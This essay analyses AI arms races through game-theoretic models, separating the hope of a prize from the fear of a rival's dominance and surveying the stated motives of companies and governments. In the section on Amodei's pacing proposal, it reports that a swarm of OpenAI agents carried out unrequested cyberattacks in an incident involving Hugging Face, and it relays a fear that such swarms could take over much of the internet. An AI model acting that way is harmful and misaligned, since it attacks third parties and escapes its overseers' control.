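# Racing to win and racing to stop a rival: how defensive motives change an AI arms race

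## What separates racing to win from racing to stop a rival?

In an AI arms race, companies or governments compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. The leading competitors are American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Chinese developers some months behind. Racers usually aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking, or superintelligence, which would greatly exceed them. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) count an actor as racing when it makes decisions about advanced AI mainly to get there before others.

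Coming first seems to matter so much because it might bring a decisive lead, an advantage large enough to dominate rivals, for example by overwhelming them militarily. AI may not be able to provide one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that being one step ahead would not be enough, and that a developer might need to reach, say, capability level 30 while its rivals are still at level 15. Rivals can keep the gap smaller than that by stealing or copying models. Still, many of those who race, or who urge their country to race, act on the belief that a decisive lead is possible.

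Someone can want to be first in an AI race because of what the lead would bring them, such as wealth or military power, or because they fear what a rival would do with it. People who say "We must win" can mean either, and they usually mean some of both.

### Four ways a race can end

For either side, a race can end in four ways: that side gains a decisive lead, its rival does, nobody does, or there is a disaster, meaning a catastrophe from unsafe AI that harms every side, whoever caused it. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) use the same four outcomes in *Safety Not Guaranteed* to model two states racing for a risky technology. Nobody gains a decisive lead if both sides stop, but this can also happen if both carry on and stay level.

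It is convenient to treat "nobody does" as zero and measure everything else from there, in arbitrary units:

- W is the size of the prize motive: what a side gains from its own decisive lead, compared with nobody having one.
- L is the size of the defensive motive: what a side loses if its rival gains a decisive lead, compared with nobody having one.
- D is the loss from a disaster.
- r is the probability that racing ends in disaster.

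The two motives then give different values to the same endings.

| | Own lead | Nobody leads | Rival leads | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure prize-seeker (L = 0) | W | 0 | 0 | −D |
| Pure defender (W = 0) | 0 | 0 | −L | −D |
| Mixed racer | W | 0 | −L | −D |

A pure prize-seeker wants to win the prize, but if it loses, it doesn't care who wins. A pure defender values leading no more than having nobody lead, so it races only to keep its rival from coming first. Most real racers belong in the bottom row. For example, a government with W = 10 and L = 30 is mostly a defender, but it would still enjoy winning.

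L depends heavily on who the rival is. Stafford and colleagues note that Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed just because the United States was developing a new weapon, whereas Russia might. L is also smaller if the loser shares some of the benefits of the winner's AI, as it may. The model by Stafford and colleagues combines both motives into one number, enmity, which rates a rival's victory on a scale from as good as one's own safe victory to as bad as disaster.

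The table does not specify whether a disaster is worse than a rival's victory. Most models are built on the assumption that it is, which has a famous precedent. In 1942, physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, worried that the explosion might ignite the oceans or the atmosphere. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) quotes the reaction of Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. As Polborn points out, someone who took this literally would accept no extra risk to win. Compton did accept some risk, later saying he would stop the project if the chance of igniting the earth was more than about three in a million.

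The risk of catastrophe, r, can vary. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it depends on how developers build and test their systems. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes a 15 percent risk when a state races with standard safety measures. If D is 100, the expected loss is 15 units, which the state has to weigh against whatever it gains by coming first.

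It is easy to overlook the possibility of neither side racing. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) gives the example of a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared three cases (Britain builds, Russia builds, both build) and favoured building. Jervis noted that it left out the case in which neither side built, and that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

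### When the worry is a careless rival

A developer that does not fear domination may still hurry because it thinks that its rival is careless and that the world is safer if somebody more careful gets there first. L does not capture this other defensive motive. Katja Grace, writing in Time in 2023, described the worry among Western researchers that if a safer lab pauses, the future might be in the hands of a more reckless one.

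Suppose a developer has W = 0 and L = 0. It expects its rival to race whatever happens, with a 20 percent chance of disaster, and thinks it could do the same work with a 5 percent chance. With D = 100, finishing first is worth 15 units to the developer, purely because the chance of disaster falls. This holds only if finishing first stops the rival. It does in the model of Stafford and colleagues, because a win ends the game before the other player can cause a disaster. They identify this as a separate incentive to act early.

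But this reasoning is fragile, because two rivals can each believe they are the careful one and then both hurry. Hurrying also raises the careful developer's own risk, and once that risk reaches 20 percent, the justification no longer holds.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

A side's best choice in a race depends partly on what its rival does, which is why much of the literature uses game theory. The central concept is equilibrium, a set of choices in which no side would gain by changing its own choice alone. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. A game can therefore have several equilibria, and an equilibrium need not be good for anyone.

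People who think an AI race is unavoidable usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers to free a robber who confesses if the other stays silent. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither confessed than if both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the numbers below to set out the AI version, which they argue against. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, and only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

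| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. The only equilibrium is for both to race, which gets them 2 each when they would have had 3 each if both had held back.

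The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag and eat well, but only if everyone stays at their post, and any of them can leave to chase a rabbit instead. Swapping the 3s and the 4s in the first table turns it into a stag hunt.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A prefers to hold back if B does, and prefers to race if B races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and both sides prefer restraint, but they can still end up racing. Jervis writes that a hunter in a stag hunt might desert because he doubts that another hunter understands the situation, can control himself when a rabbit runs past, or trusts everybody else. Voicing the doubt makes things worse, because it gives the others a reason to desert first.

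Jervis also noted that a prisoner's dilemma contains "offensive as well as defensive incentives to defect". The defensive incentive, present in both tables, is the gain from 0 to 2 from racing when the rival races, rather than being the only one to hold back. The offensive incentive is the gain from 3 to 4 from racing when the rival holds back, which the stag hunt lacks. Which table fits AI is disputed. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that a large enough chance of disaster turns the race into a stag hunt.

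### Why speed competes with safety

Cutting corners means giving up testing, safeguards or safety research to move faster. Developers are tempted to do this only because safety, which Roussel and colleagues call "a tax on capability", requires several kinds of sacrifice.

Computing power is the easiest resource to measure. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI runs a system that reads its models' step-by-step reasoning and passes anything suspicious to an automated investigator. OpenAI estimates that the system uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use to run. OpenAI could have used that capacity to improve its models.

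Developers have even less time to spare when rivals are close. Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its security and the model's alignment (roughly, how reliably it acts as its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that this is a very substantial delay when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the same post, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety work.

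Racing also leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a case in which racing doubles the pace of development. Each generation of models is then replaced twice as quickly, so researchers have half the time to study it or use it for safety work.

In Polborn's model, restraint can lower the chance of a disaster for everybody, but it also lowers the restrained player's own chance of winning. Because the least restrained player alone determines the chance of disaster, a player who is more careful than its rival gives up some of its chance of winning without reducing the chance of disaster. Fear can make this worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable to them (a very large L in the notation above).

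### Security and greed, fear and greed

The distinction between the two motives is much older than AI. Its best-known recent exponent in international relations is the political scientist Charles Glaser. His theory, which he explained in GW Research (2011), separates states that want only security, and so want to keep things as they are, from "greedy" states that want to change things in their own favour. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, adds that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state. An insecure state is harder to deal with because of the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe.

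Glaser thinks some states have both motives. In the full Foreign Affairs article (2024), he suggests that Russia may have wanted Ukraine for its own sake and also felt threatened by NATO's expansion. Such a state is prone to aggression even when it is certain that its adversary wants only security, and insecurity gives it another reason. This is close to giving every racer both a W and an L, though the fit is imperfect because an AI company's prize may be profit rather than territory or status.

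Psychologists similarly split the temptation to defect into greed and fear, a distinction that goes back to *A reparameterization of the prisoner's dilemma game* (Coombs, 1973). Greed is what a player gains by defecting against someone who cooperates, and fear is usually what a player saves by defecting against someone who defects. In the prisoner's dilemma above, greed is 4 − 3 = 1 and fear is 2 − 0 = 2. In the stag hunt, fear is still 2 but greed is −1.

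If we ignore disasters and assume that each side has an even chance of winning when both race, greed equals W. Fear equals (W + L)/2 rather than L, because a side that joins a race already under way gains a half chance of the prize and a half chance of escaping domination. So a player can act from "fear" in the psychologists' sense and still be partly after the prize.

### Why the motive is hard to see

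Both kinds of racer build the same thing. They buy the same chips and compete for the same researchers, and a system that could prevent a rival from dominating could probably also dominate the rival. Similarly, Glaser points out that a state preparing its army for defense can look just like one preparing to attack.

Official statements don't settle the matter either. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 safety framework that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). A company might write that because it feared a reckless rival's dominance or because it feared for its market share. A company racing to win also has good reason to describe its motives as defensive, since defence sounds better.

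Mearsheimer (2011), in *Realists as Idealists*, a critical review of Glaser's theory, denies that states can meaningfully signal their intentions to each other. That may be too strong, but even a correct reading of a rival's motives can go out of date because, as Jervis stresses, leaders cannot bind their successors.

A side's motive can change what people do even though its rival can't see it. It might affect how safely the side races, meaning how large an r it will accept for the sake of speed, and whether it races at all, particularly once its rival offers to stop. It might also affect how the rival reacts, although the rival has to guess at the motive from the side's chips and models.

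## Which motives do AI companies and governments give?

Almost everyone who publicly explains why they are in the AI race mentions a rival. Some want to be ahead of that rival, others only want to avoid being behind it, and the same person often gives both reasons.

### OpenAI and "someone other than Google"

In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if AI was going to be developed anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world and the people building it would earn what they might at a startup. Internal Tech Emails reproduces the email in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

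Altman's reason is mainly defensive. He considered the case in which nobody builds AI but dismissed it as unrealistic, whereas the British memorandum on the Seistan railway left out the case in which nobody builds the railway. Giving the technology to the world would also mean giving up most of the prize, apart from the startup pay.

Musk feared that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would win. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes him as writing that this would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, hoped to shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company", according to the *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*.

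By 2017, OpenAI's founders feared each other too. Musk wanted to be chief executive, and two of his co-founders objected. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes their warning that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". The founders had formed OpenAI partly to prevent any single company from having such control.

The emails became public largely through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The founders wrote them in private, so the emails are probably better evidence of motive than a press release. But Altman was asking for help from someone who worried about Google, which gave him a reason to dwell on Google.

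OpenAI has since focused on a different rival. In its account of the dispute with Musk, OpenAI calls itself the leading AI research lab and writes that it is critical for the United States to remain the global leader in AI. Someone could want the United States to lead either for the sake of winning or to stop a rival from winning.

### Why Anthropic builds what it fears

Former OpenAI executives, including Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Some of its staff think that AI could kill everyone. ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, as saying the chance of this is above 10 percent within the next decade.

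In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", but that building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to show that a careful developer can succeed commercially, so that companies start to compete on safety. Amodei calls this a race to the top.

The benefits of AI are a reason to build it, but not to be first. A cure for cancer is worth as much to patients whether or not anyone has a decisive lead, so it does not belong in W. The threat from authoritarian powers does belong in L, which Amodei thinks is very large. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote, "AI-enabled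 authoritarianism terrifies me". He listed AI companies as the next tier of risk, and admitted that this was awkward to say as the head of one.

Anthropic's plan to set a careful example for other AI companies depends on commercial success, since nobody would imitate a careful company that failed. It is therefore hard to infer Anthropic's motive from its revenue, because the company would need the revenue whether it wanted profit for its own sake or influence over other companies.

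### Amodei's proposal to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued for pacing, or deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also carried out unrequested cyberattacks in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

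He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
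- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) calls the proposal's limit "the China clause". Under this clause, American companies can slow down only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more, Amodei argues, those projects would take the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and even if nothing went wrong, China could then dominate democracies militarily.

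Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe. If the two countries were level, he said, it would have to worry about both unsafe Chinese AI and Chinese domination, and would have no time to spare. He wants a lead even for defensive purposes because he expects a level race to be more dangerous, whereas the pure defender in the earlier table would be content if nobody led.

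There is also some prize motive in the essay. Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Someone who cared only about defence would not need to protect commercial advantage, though a chief executive with investors could hardly avoid mentioning it.

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A country that leads on a benchmark still needs minerals, factories, energy and trained military units to build and use drones, and it may lead in some of these while trailing in others. If he is right, L could be much smaller for a rival slightly ahead in models than for one with a decisive lead in everything.

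### What American officials say

The White House mostly gave the benefits of winning as reasons to race in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. It described a race for global dominance and wrote that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and reap economic and military benefits.

President Trump made his best-known remark on the subject in Ireland the day after Amodei's essay, when reporters asked him whether the industry should slow down. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The remark fits both motives equally well, because America gets W if it wins and loses L if China wins. Trump also suggested that winning would help deal with AI's risks, but he did not explain how.

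Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, gave a mainly defensive reason for opposing a moratorium on AI. He said the country would lose its edge over China, with "serious national security implications for every American family". But he also thought that companies could slow themselves down if they wanted to, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). If he believed that any slowdown would give China a dangerous lead, he should have objected to a voluntary one too. He may have objected to government control as much as to losing ground.

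Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, made the most purely defensive statement. He said in September that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" and there would be "no day after tomorrow". Taken literally, this makes a Chinese victory as bad as a disaster, which puts it at or near the top of the enmity scale. In June he had already called China getting ahead America's biggest risk on AI, as Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) adds that he put this risk above people's worries about safety and unemployment, in *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026). He also thought China was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead, so the lead was also worth keeping as a bargaining tool.

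### Is China racing towards AGI?

All of these American arguments depend on a rival that would continue if the United States slowed down. Chinese officials do not describe China as such a rival. In May 2026, after Trump visited China and the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two countries should work together to develop and govern AI for the common good. His statement is weak evidence of China's motives, since a diplomat would be unlikely to announce a plan to dominate even if there were one.

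China's national AI plan of 2017 set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. This is a prize motive because the aim is to lead, but a country could reach that goal through robotics or factory automation without being first to AGI.

Scholars disagree about how much further China's aims go. *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), by William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University, assessed Chinese scientific papers and concluded that China's public claim to be working towards AGI was genuine. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review by a critic of American export controls, describes the developers of China's most advanced models as civilian companies focused on civilian uses, with little or no connection to the military. It argues that American policymakers have made the arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy. It also says that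 officials in Beijing knew of the idea that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage, but had probably not thought through its implications.

These two positions can be reconciled, because working towards AGI is not necessarily racing, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define as making decisions mainly to get there before others. Chinese researchers could be seriously pursuing AGI while their government cares more about putting existing AI to use. But the Cairo Review essay is over a year old, and neither work can establish what China's leaders want now.

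At least one Chinese developer has given a defensive motive similar to the American ones. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026 that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates his post, in which he fears a future where a few technology companies hold most resources and everyone else makes do with feeble AI. He also felt that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because other companies would automate his job even if he slacked off. Liu speaks for himself, not for DeepSeek or Beijing. Still, his worry about Anthropic, which was founded by people who left OpenAI, is much like Altman's worry about Google in 2015.

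### Is defence a cover for ambition?

Many critics suspect that companies talk about China because it is good for business. The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) describes competition with China as an argument the industry has used for years to fend off regulation. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says he thinks Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg see the race mainly as an economic one, and that Amodei is unusual in his concern about authoritarian control.

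In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) extends this suspicion to Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointing out that the company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it down. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of 30 trillion dollars. A leader might favor pacing to stop its rivals from catching up. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, so he doubts that the industry should police itself.

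If the financial pressure is strong enough, it may not matter much whether executives who call for restraint are sincere. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, where neither will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Both companies were preparing to go public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week of the calls for restraint, so slowing down would have been expensive even for executives who sincerely wanted to.

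Amodei replies that Anthropic has tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit", and has kept calling for regulation even when this brought accusations of hype or regulatory capture (shaping the rules to suit itself). In June 2026 he proposed compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block those that pose unacceptable risks. These rules would bind Anthropic too, so the proposal is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company cites China merely to avoid regulation. It does not rule out a commercial motive, because a rich company can afford testing more easily than a poor one.

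David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the chief executives that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Amodei could respond that such an agreement may need government help to be legal and would not bind China, but a company could still slow down on its own.

### What a defender would do differently

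Conduct is better evidence than speeches, as long as the two motives would lead to different conduct. They should differ in at least these situations:

| Situation | Pure defender | Pure prize-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| The rival clearly falls back or stops | Eases off, since a lead is worth nothing to it | Carries on towards the prize |
| It could share its lead safely | Shares | Keeps the lead to itself |
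| Both sides could verify each other's restraint | Accepts, if its secrets stay safe | Avoids giving up the chance to win |

A prize-seeker who was afraid enough of disaster might also slow down and accept inspection, so none of this would be proof.

OpenAI has come closest to facing the first situation. Google did not reach AGI first, and OpenAI came to see itself as the leading lab, but OpenAI did not slow down. It still had rivals, though, since Google never dropped out and others joined. American officials likewise treat their country's lead as a reason to keep going. That fits a defensive motive if China could catch up quickly, but it leaves open how large a lead would be enough. Amodei at least gives a rule for using the lead to work on safety.

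Companies' record on sharing AI is mixed. OpenAI's founders planned to give their technology to the world, but their successors are preparing to sell shares in the company. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, the numbers needed to run it, and Liu wants the best AI to be open and cheap for everyone. But a company that is behind has less to lose by sharing, and can win users by it. Amodei told ChinaTalk that companies that start by releasing their weights often stop once they need to make a profit. His own plan is for democracies to share chips freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries, while gradually admitting any country that meets the group's standards. Anthropic has also given up some sales to keep its models from adversaries. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, said it was the only leading developer to bar majority Chinese-owned firms anywhere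 in the world. A sincere defender should be willing to lose those sales, but the ban also keeps the best models away from competitors.

The American government's conduct does not fit Bessent's words very well. If nothing else would matter once China took the lead, it is odd that the administration has let Nvidia sell China the H200, an advanced AI chip, under a rare exemption from its export controls. Nvidia usually defends such sales by arguing that Chinese customers would otherwise buy from Huawei and strengthen a Chinese chipmaker. That could be a defensive reason, but Nvidia also profits from the sales.

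Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators is the clearest acceptance of verification so far. They could show other American companies and the public that Anthropic was keeping its promises, which would help with democratic coordination. Johnson also supports independent auditors for AI companies and thinks Trump and Xi Jinping should "keep tabs and make commitments to one another", but he rejects a transnational agency to regulate AI. In October 2026, Bessent said the United States would propose an emergency notification system to China (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). Such a system could help both countries respond to an accident, but it would not let either check whether the other had slowed down.

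## Does fear of a rival cut safety more than hope of a prize?

Even in a race that nobody is going to stop, each racer has to decide how much testing and safety research to give up for speed. Much of the work on this decision goes back to a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that model, fear of a rival cuts safety more than an equally large hope of a prize does, because a racer that hopes for a prize would lose it in a disaster.

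### How much safety each team gives up

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.9 causes a disaster one time in ten. The losing teams never finish their AI, so their precautions make no difference.

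The larger μ is, the less a team improves its chance of winning by being reckless. If μ is 10, two teams' capabilities typically differ by about three points, and a team that gave up all its precautions would gain only one point. If μ is 0.1, a slightly more reckless team almost always wins.

Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. In the simplest version, the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

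Now suppose all n teams have chosen the same safety level, s, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount, ε.

- **The gain.** Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it, and letting an equally careful rival win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ.
- **The cost.** The team would have won 1/n of the time anyway. In those cases it is now more likely, by ε, to cause a disaster and end up with 0 instead of 1. The expected cost is ε/n.

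In equilibrium the two are equal, which gives

s = μ/(en)

as long as μ is smaller than en. If μ is larger, cutting corners costs more than it gains even for a perfectly safe team, so every team chooses s = 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

When two teams race with μ = 1 and the maximum enmity of 1, each settles at a safety level of 0.5. Adding a third team lowers this to 0.33. Each team then wins less often, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter, but it gains as much as before from cutting corners.

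### Separating the two motives

Armstrong and colleagues do not break enmity down by motive. The following breakdown is not theirs, but it uses their payoffs. In terms of W, L and D, a racer's own safe victory is worth W + D more than a disaster and W + L more than its rival's victory. Enmity is the second difference as a share of the first:

e = (W + L)/(W + D)

The prize, W, is in both the numerator and the denominator. A larger W makes winning more attractive, but it also gives a team more to lose in a disaster, because winning carelessly may destroy the prize. L is only in the numerator, so a racer that fears its rival more has a stronger reason to hurry and no additional reason to be careful.

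The rows below show how much this matters for two identical teams with μ = 1 and D = 100. In every row, winning is worth 80 units more than losing, but the motives behind that difference vary.

| Prize motive (W) | Defensive motive (L) | Enmity (e) | Safety (s) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 0.44 | 1 | 0% |
| 60 | 20 | 0.50 | 1 | 0% |
| 40 | 40 | 0.57 | 0.875 | 12.5% |
| 20 | 60 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 25% |
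| 0 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.625 | 37.5% |

Two pure prize-seekers take every precaution, while two pure defenders run a 37.5 percent risk of disaster.

If a third prize-seeker joins the first two, however, safety falls to 0.75 and the risk rises from zero to 25 percent. Three defenders would run a 58 percent risk. A large enough prize also makes two prize-seekers neglect safety. A pure prize-seeker with W = 400 has the same enmity, 0.8, as a pure defender with L = 80, so it cuts safety by the same amount. To match a defender with L = 95, it would need a prize of 1,900.

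If L is below D, enmity cannot exceed 1, however large the prize. If L equals D, enmity is 1 whatever the prize. A racer prefers disaster to defeat only if L is greater than D. Armstrong and colleagues leave such racers out of their paper, but by the same formula, a larger prize would make them more careful, because it would give them more reason to avoid disaster.

Suppose instead that a pure prize-seeker with W = 80 races a pure defender with L = 80 under the same rules. The prize-seeker settles at a safety level of about 0.91 and the defender at about 0.82, and the risk of disaster is about 14 percent. The prize-seeker would have been perfectly safe against another prize-seeker, but it lowers its safety level here because the defender is less careful and wins about 58 percent of the time.

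### When the prize is enough

These results depend heavily on D, and racers may disagree about what to count in it. A government might include the deaths of its citizens, while a company might include only its own future profits. For such a company, the prize could easily be larger than D.

This is how Gan (2026) models AI companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three labs each have a business that a catastrophe would destroy, and one of them will also win a prize worth three times that business. None of the labs fears domination by a rival. In the notation used here, W is 3, L is 0 and D is 1, which makes enmity 0.75, close to that of the pure defender in the table.

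Gan's labs set their precautions indirectly, by choosing how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. If they go slower, safety research has more time to catch up. When they race, they put half of their computing power into capability research and take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If arriving early did not improve a lab's odds of winning the prize, the labs would take 55 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 12 percent. A rule that held all three labs to the pace best for them jointly would lower it to 6 percent.

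So hope alone can produce a very dangerous race, though Gan's numbers are not evidence that it has. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at that speed. How much of the danger to blame on the prize is also unclear, because labs race partly for another reason, which is that each counts only its own share of the danger it creates, and the answer depends on which cause is removed first. Ending the contest for the prize first removes over 90 percent of the avoidable risk, but the contest accounts for only about 39 percent if the labs first start counting all the danger they create.

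Fear is still the more dangerous motive in this model when the amounts at stake are equal. Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the hazard (roughly, the danger added up over time) before a racing lab will accept it. Suppose each of the three labs has a business worth 100. If the winner gains 80 and the losers lose nothing, a lab accepts the delay when it lowers the hazard by about 0.04. If the winner gains nothing and each loser loses 80, the delay has to lower the hazard by about 0.09. Gan does not consider the second case, but a small change to the formula covers it. Much as in the 2013 model, the gap arises because a lab that expects a prize has more to lose in a catastrophe.

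In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that under some market structures, firms may even race towards something they should expect to leave them worse off, and that consolidation can sometimes help.

Sharing a prize can make it less dangerous. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the 2013 model a pledge by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. Losing then matters less, because some of the winner's money goes to causes that the losers also value. Suppose firms with an enmity of 0.8 pledge half of the prize and consider the donations 40 percent as bad as a disaster, because they would rather have had the money. Their effective enmity falls to 0.5, which is low enough for two teams to choose full safety when μ = 1.

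Donations from the winner should work better when racers are driven by hope of a prize than when they are driven by fear of a rival. They can reassure a company that worries about missing out on profits, but probably not a government that fears military domination. That government would want a promise not to dominate, but Bova and colleagues note that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promises.

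### Does a worse disaster make racers more careful?

In the 2013 model, fear of a rival cuts safety more than hope of a prize does. If D rises from 100 to 160, the two pure defenders in the table go from a safety level of 0.625 to full safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025), which models two players deciding when to deploy AGI, reaches the opposite conclusion.

In Tan's model, the player that deploys second gets almost nothing, and a player suffers as much from its rival's disaster as from its own. Waiting therefore offers no protection, and the size of the disaster does not affect the decision to deploy. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy even though they should expect to lose by it. A worse disaster enlarges this region because it lowers the expected result without changing what the players do.

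The two models differ on whether a racer's own caution makes a disaster less likely. In the 2013 model, a team that takes more care and still wins makes everyone safer. Tan's players take the rival's acceleration as given, and holding back only leaves the decision to the rival. Tan's assumption seems reasonable for a developer that has finished a risky system and knows that its rival is about to launch an equally risky one. It is less convincing for the years before that, when a developer that tests its systems properly can prevent some disasters by winning.

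Differences in carefulness matter too. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* (2018), a forum post that draws on joint work with Nuño Sempere, gives a more general rule for two players. A player should move effort from safety to speed only if

(proportional fall in its chance of building safe AI) ÷ (proportional rise in its chance of winning)

is less than the share of expected value it would lose if its rival won instead.

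If both players are equally careful, that share is simply enmity. If the rival is more careless, the share is larger. In the earlier example, a developer with W = 0 and L = 0 would run a 5 percent risk of disaster, while its rival would run a 20 percent risk. The developer's enmity is 0, but it would lose about 16 percent of the expected value if the rival won, so it has some reason to hurry. For a pure defender with L = 80 and D = 100, the same careless rival raises the share only from 80 to 83 percent, because the defender would already lose most of the value if an equally careful rival won.

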